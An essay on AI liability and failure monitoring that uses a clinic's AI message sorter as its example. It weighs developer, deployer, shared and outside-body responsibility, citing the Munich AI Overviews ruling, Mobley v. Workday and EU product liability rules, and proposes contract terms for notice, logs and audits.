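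*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) uses a mathematical model to compare making the user liable for harm with making the developer liable. In one example, a doctor gets a recommendation from an AI system that has sound information with probability *ρ*. Without sound information, the system's recommendation is right half the time, so overall it is right with probability (1 + *ρ*)/2, or 90% of the time if *ρ* is 0.8. The doctor can put effort into checking whether the information is sound. If the doctor is liable for any harm, the doctor has the right incentive to check, but the developer has no incentive to improve the system. If the developer is liable, the developer invests in accuracy, but the doctor's incentive to check is distorted.

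In this model, making the deployer liable can be worthwhile only if it leads to checking. Once the system is accurate enough that checking is unnecessary, developer liability works better. A better system can also do harm in the model, by making people stop checking while checking is still worthwhile. The model contains no data, and it assumes that only liability makes developers improve their products, though customers can also push them to improve by leaving. Because it covers checks on single outputs, it applies better to a nurse who rereads one message than to a review of a weekly sample. Still, it is a good reason to be suspicious of any rule that makes the clinic liable without making it more likely to check.

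A clinic may also lack the evidence it needs to do its duty. Jankov and Piernot (2026) write in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that must explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence for it. Companies that connect their software to an AI service often log the inputs and outputs, but not the model's version, the prompt, the retrieved documents or the thresholds. A clinic with such a log can prove that the sorter labelled a message "routine" in September, but not which version of the sorter did so.

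Responsibility can also shift within the deployer, from managers to whoever was on duty. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the tank that mattered, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored a recurring problem with clogged filters, but early headlines blamed human error.

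If deployers are primarily responsible for detecting failures, the duty at the clinic should fall on the organisation and the managers who decide how much time the nurse has to read messages. This is so even though the nurse would be the obvious person to blame for skimming past a message about a heart attack among 820 labelled routine.

### Developers first

Segal (2026), in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, argues that courts put too much responsibility on the person closest to the injury. A doctor, driver or loan officer looks like the cheapest cost avoider but has little control over risks that arise inside the system. Segal would place liability on the "best algorithmic risk governor", the party best able to observe and manage risks across the whole population. Signs of such a party include control over training data, model design and monitoring infrastructure.

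This argument is persuasive for failures that are visible only across many cases. In the clinic's case, though, no single company fits the description. The developer controls the training data, the integrator can compare clinics, and neither would see the managers refuse appointments.

Responsibility for detecting failures is much easier to assign when one company both builds and runs a system. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich granted an interim injunction against Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). The summaries had falsely connected two publishing companies with subscription scams. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, none of the linked sources made that connection, and the first one cited didn't mention the publishers. The court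 treated the summaries as Google's own statements because Google had introduced the system and alone controlled its algorithms. It added that Google could have checked the summaries against their sources.

Schneier uses this ruling to support deployer responsibility, but it supports developer responsibility equally well, since Google is both developer and deployer. It therefore can't show how a court would divide duties between two companies. It also doesn't establish a duty to monitor. The publishers had already complained, so the court left open whether Google must check anything before it receives a complaint. The ruling is preliminary, and Google has said it will appeal, according to Security Management.

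*Mobley v. Workday* is a better test because the supplier and its customers are separate. Derek Mobley, a job applicant, alleges that Workday's applicant-screening software discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday sells the software to employers and did not itself consider hiring him, but in July 2024 a federal court in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' "agent". Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that employers had plausibly delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

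In May 2025, the court conditionally certified a group claim for age discrimination that may cover millions of applicants, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). In January 2026, Workday argued that federal age law doesn't protect applicants from neutral practices with unequal effects, HR Dive reported. The judge rejected that argument in March, though Bussing thinks the order changed little (*What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*). In summer 2026, the judge let claims under California law continue and refused Workday an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In these rulings, the court allowed the claims to proceed but did not decide whether the software discriminates.

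The agency theory fits what each party can observe. An employer with a few dozen older applicants might never notice a pattern, while a supplier could compare applicants across all its customers. Under the theory, the supplier's responsibility also grows as customers leave more decisions to its software. The clinic's integrator would therefore have a stronger duty to look for failures if its product refused appointments automatically than if it only put messages in order for a nurse.

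#### Product liability and the proposed laws

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will add pressure on those who make AI systems. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a defective sorter injures a patient, the patient can claim against its manufacturer, here the integrator, without proving that anyone was careless. The patient must still prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but courts can order the company to disclose evidence. Courts can also presume a defect or a link that is likely but excessively hard to prove because the technology is complex. The developer may be liable too, as the maker of a defective component.

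The directive gives manufacturers a reason to keep monitoring their products after the sale. A manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that a defect appeared later if it came from an update under the manufacturer's control, or from a failure to supply an update needed for safety. But the directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data. Discrimination alone is not enough for a claim, so the directive wouldn't help somebody like Mobley. It also generally doesn't apply to the clinic, which only uses the sorter.

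A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims easier, including claims against organisations that use AI, by letting courts presume part of what a victim normally has to prove. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that some members of the European Parliament now want new rules that cover the whole chain of companies. For now, a patient whom the managers turned away would have to rely on ordinary national law.

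The draft US SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). This rule is better suited to cases where an AI agent breaks into another company's computers than to cases where a sorter mislabels a message.

### Shared duties

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) and similar works start from the fact that several parties contribute to most failures. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. It points out that two companies' technologies may interact to create a risk that appears only when a customer uses them together. *Governing AI Agents* uses two criteria, the ability to prevent harm and the resources to remedy it.

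Cobbe and colleagues argue that responsibility should depend on what each company does, regardless of how its contract describes its role. They cite the EU's highest court, which has repeatedly looked beyond what contracts say in data protection cases and has generally not held companies responsible for stages they don't influence. They also criticised the draft AI Act for making some customers responsible for how a system was built and tested, since customers that can't meet this duty have an incentive to pretend that they can.

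Colorado's new law takes a similar approach after harm has occurred. In discrimination cases about important decisions that software influenced, courts will divide responsibility between developers and deployers according to how much each was at fault, as *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) explains. That seems fair, but a court can do it only if somebody kept records of who changed what and when.

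Even people who apply the same cost test reach different results. Logue concludes in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* that manufacturers and deployers should pay for all physical injuries from AI, regardless of fault. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks it unlikely that suppliers of AI tools are the cheapest avoiders when their users break securities laws. Both could be right, because a manufacturer can make a robot safer more easily than it can stop a trader from lying. Abraham and Sharkey (2026) accordingly argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that the rules should vary with the use and the harm.

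When organizations share a duty, each may assume another is doing the checking. If the integrator thinks the clinic samples Spanish messages and the clinic thinks the integrator tests them, neither will find the failure. Shared duties therefore need rules for who does each task and what information they must pass on.

### Outside bodies

The companies involved may prefer not to know about faults, because a developer that investigates one and records its findings creates evidence for a future plaintiff. Ramakrishnan (2026) calls liability alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse" for the most advanced models, since society depends heavily on their developers to discover the risks. Ramakrishnan wants government institutions or neutral experts to make sure that developers investigate properly.

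*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* argues for gathering reports from many sources, including users, auditors and researchers. An outside body could combine cases from clinics too small to detect a failure on their own, and could warn a supplier's customers about failures the supplier would prefer not to disclose. Radiologists' shared registry already does some of this.

But outsiders depend on the information others send them. A registry that receives only labels and outcomes won't contain the managers' appointment policy. Outside evaluations are also often done only once, as a participant in NIST's workshops complained, and an evaluation in March can't detect a change made to the prompt in June. Outside bodies are a useful backup, mainly for rare failures and reluctant companies, but they can't replace the people who see the system every day.

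### Dividing the work at the clinic

None of the four positions suits every failure at the clinic, so the division should depend on the failure.

| Failure | Who must look | Whom they must tell | Who must fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new prompt, cut-off or model version makes sorting worse | The integrator, before and after each release | Every clinic that uses the sorter | The integrator |
| The developer's servers or model develop a fault | The developer | The integrator, which warns the clinics | The developer |
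| One clinic's patients change | The clinic | The integrator | The integrator |
| Correct answers change everywhere, as after the inhaler recall | The integrator | Every clinic | The integrator |
| Sorting is worse for a group too small for one clinic to check | The integrator or a registry, using combined results | Every clinic and the developer | The integrator, with the developer's help |
| Managers use the scores to refuse appointments | A reviewer at the clinic who is independent of those managers | The clinic's board and the patients refused | The clinic |

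The integrator has the longest list because it can test the whole product and spread the cost over all its customers. The developer can't take over that work, since it may not know that anyone uses its model to sort patients' messages. The clinic must look for failures that depend on its own patients and staff, and protect patients while others make repairs.

The clinic's weekly sample will sometimes reveal a failure that the integrator or developer should have found first. The sample is a useful backup, but the integrator and developer must still run their own tests.

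#### What the contract needs

This division works only if information moves between the companies, and the clinic can rely on that only if its contract requires it.

The integrator should give perhaps two weeks' notice of any planned change to the model, prompt or cut-off, and same-day notice of an urgent repair. It should keep the old version available for a month so that the clinic can go back to it. The integrator can promise this only if the developer makes it a similar promise.

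The clinic also needs complete logs, including the details that Jankov and Piernot found missing from many systems. If the integrator wants to keep its prompt secret, a version number is enough to show that the prompt changed, and the integrator can store the text in case of a dispute. The clinic should keep access to its logs after the contract ends, because a patient may sue years later.

Audit access means that the clinic may test the live product, with altered messages as well as its fixed set, and share the results with other clinics. The integrator should also give the clinic the results of its own tests, broken down by language, so that the clinic can see what the integrator has not tested.

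Finally, the contract should set up a reporting channel with a named contact, a deadline for a proper answer and a duty to warn other customers about confirmed faults. Without one, a fault can persist after someone reports it, as in the Munich case. The publishers complained to Google by letter and email on 2 February 2026. According to PPC Land, Google replied that it couldn't process the email and referred them to an online form. A search on 10 February still produced a similar summary.

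A single clinic may not be able to negotiate these terms. Cobbe and colleagues note that large AI suppliers typically offer take-it-or-leave-it contracts, and the integrator may face the same problem with the developer. Twenty clinics that buy together have a better chance. If that isn't enough, lawmakers could make the terms compulsory, which would cost suppliers little compared with building the product.

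#### Is this fair to the clinic?

A clinic's owner could object that the weakest party still has to do difficult work. The clinic has few staff and little technical knowledge, while the other two companies earn money from the sorter. Once the clinic has a duty to check for failures, those companies will blame it for every failure its nurse missed, and it will become the crumple zone that Elish describes. The owner could argue that it would be simpler to make the integrator responsible for everything and let it raise its price.

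Much of this is right, and the integrator could reasonably supply the sampling software and pay for the nurse's time. But paying more would not let it see how the clinic makes decisions. If the integrator were liable for refused appointments, it would probably add a clause forbidding them and never learn whether the clinic obeyed it. Clearview's terms already warned police not to rely on a match alone, but Angela Lipps was still jailed.

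It is fairer to limit the clinic's duty to tasks it can perform: checking its sample, auditing its own decisions and reporting problems promptly. If it has done these things, it shouldn't have to pay for a fault in the sorter that its sample was too small to reveal. A very small clinic could share a reviewer with neighbouring clinics. A clinic that can't arrange even that has no good way to tell whether the sorter still works for its patients, so it shouldn't use the sorter to decide which messages wait until the next day.
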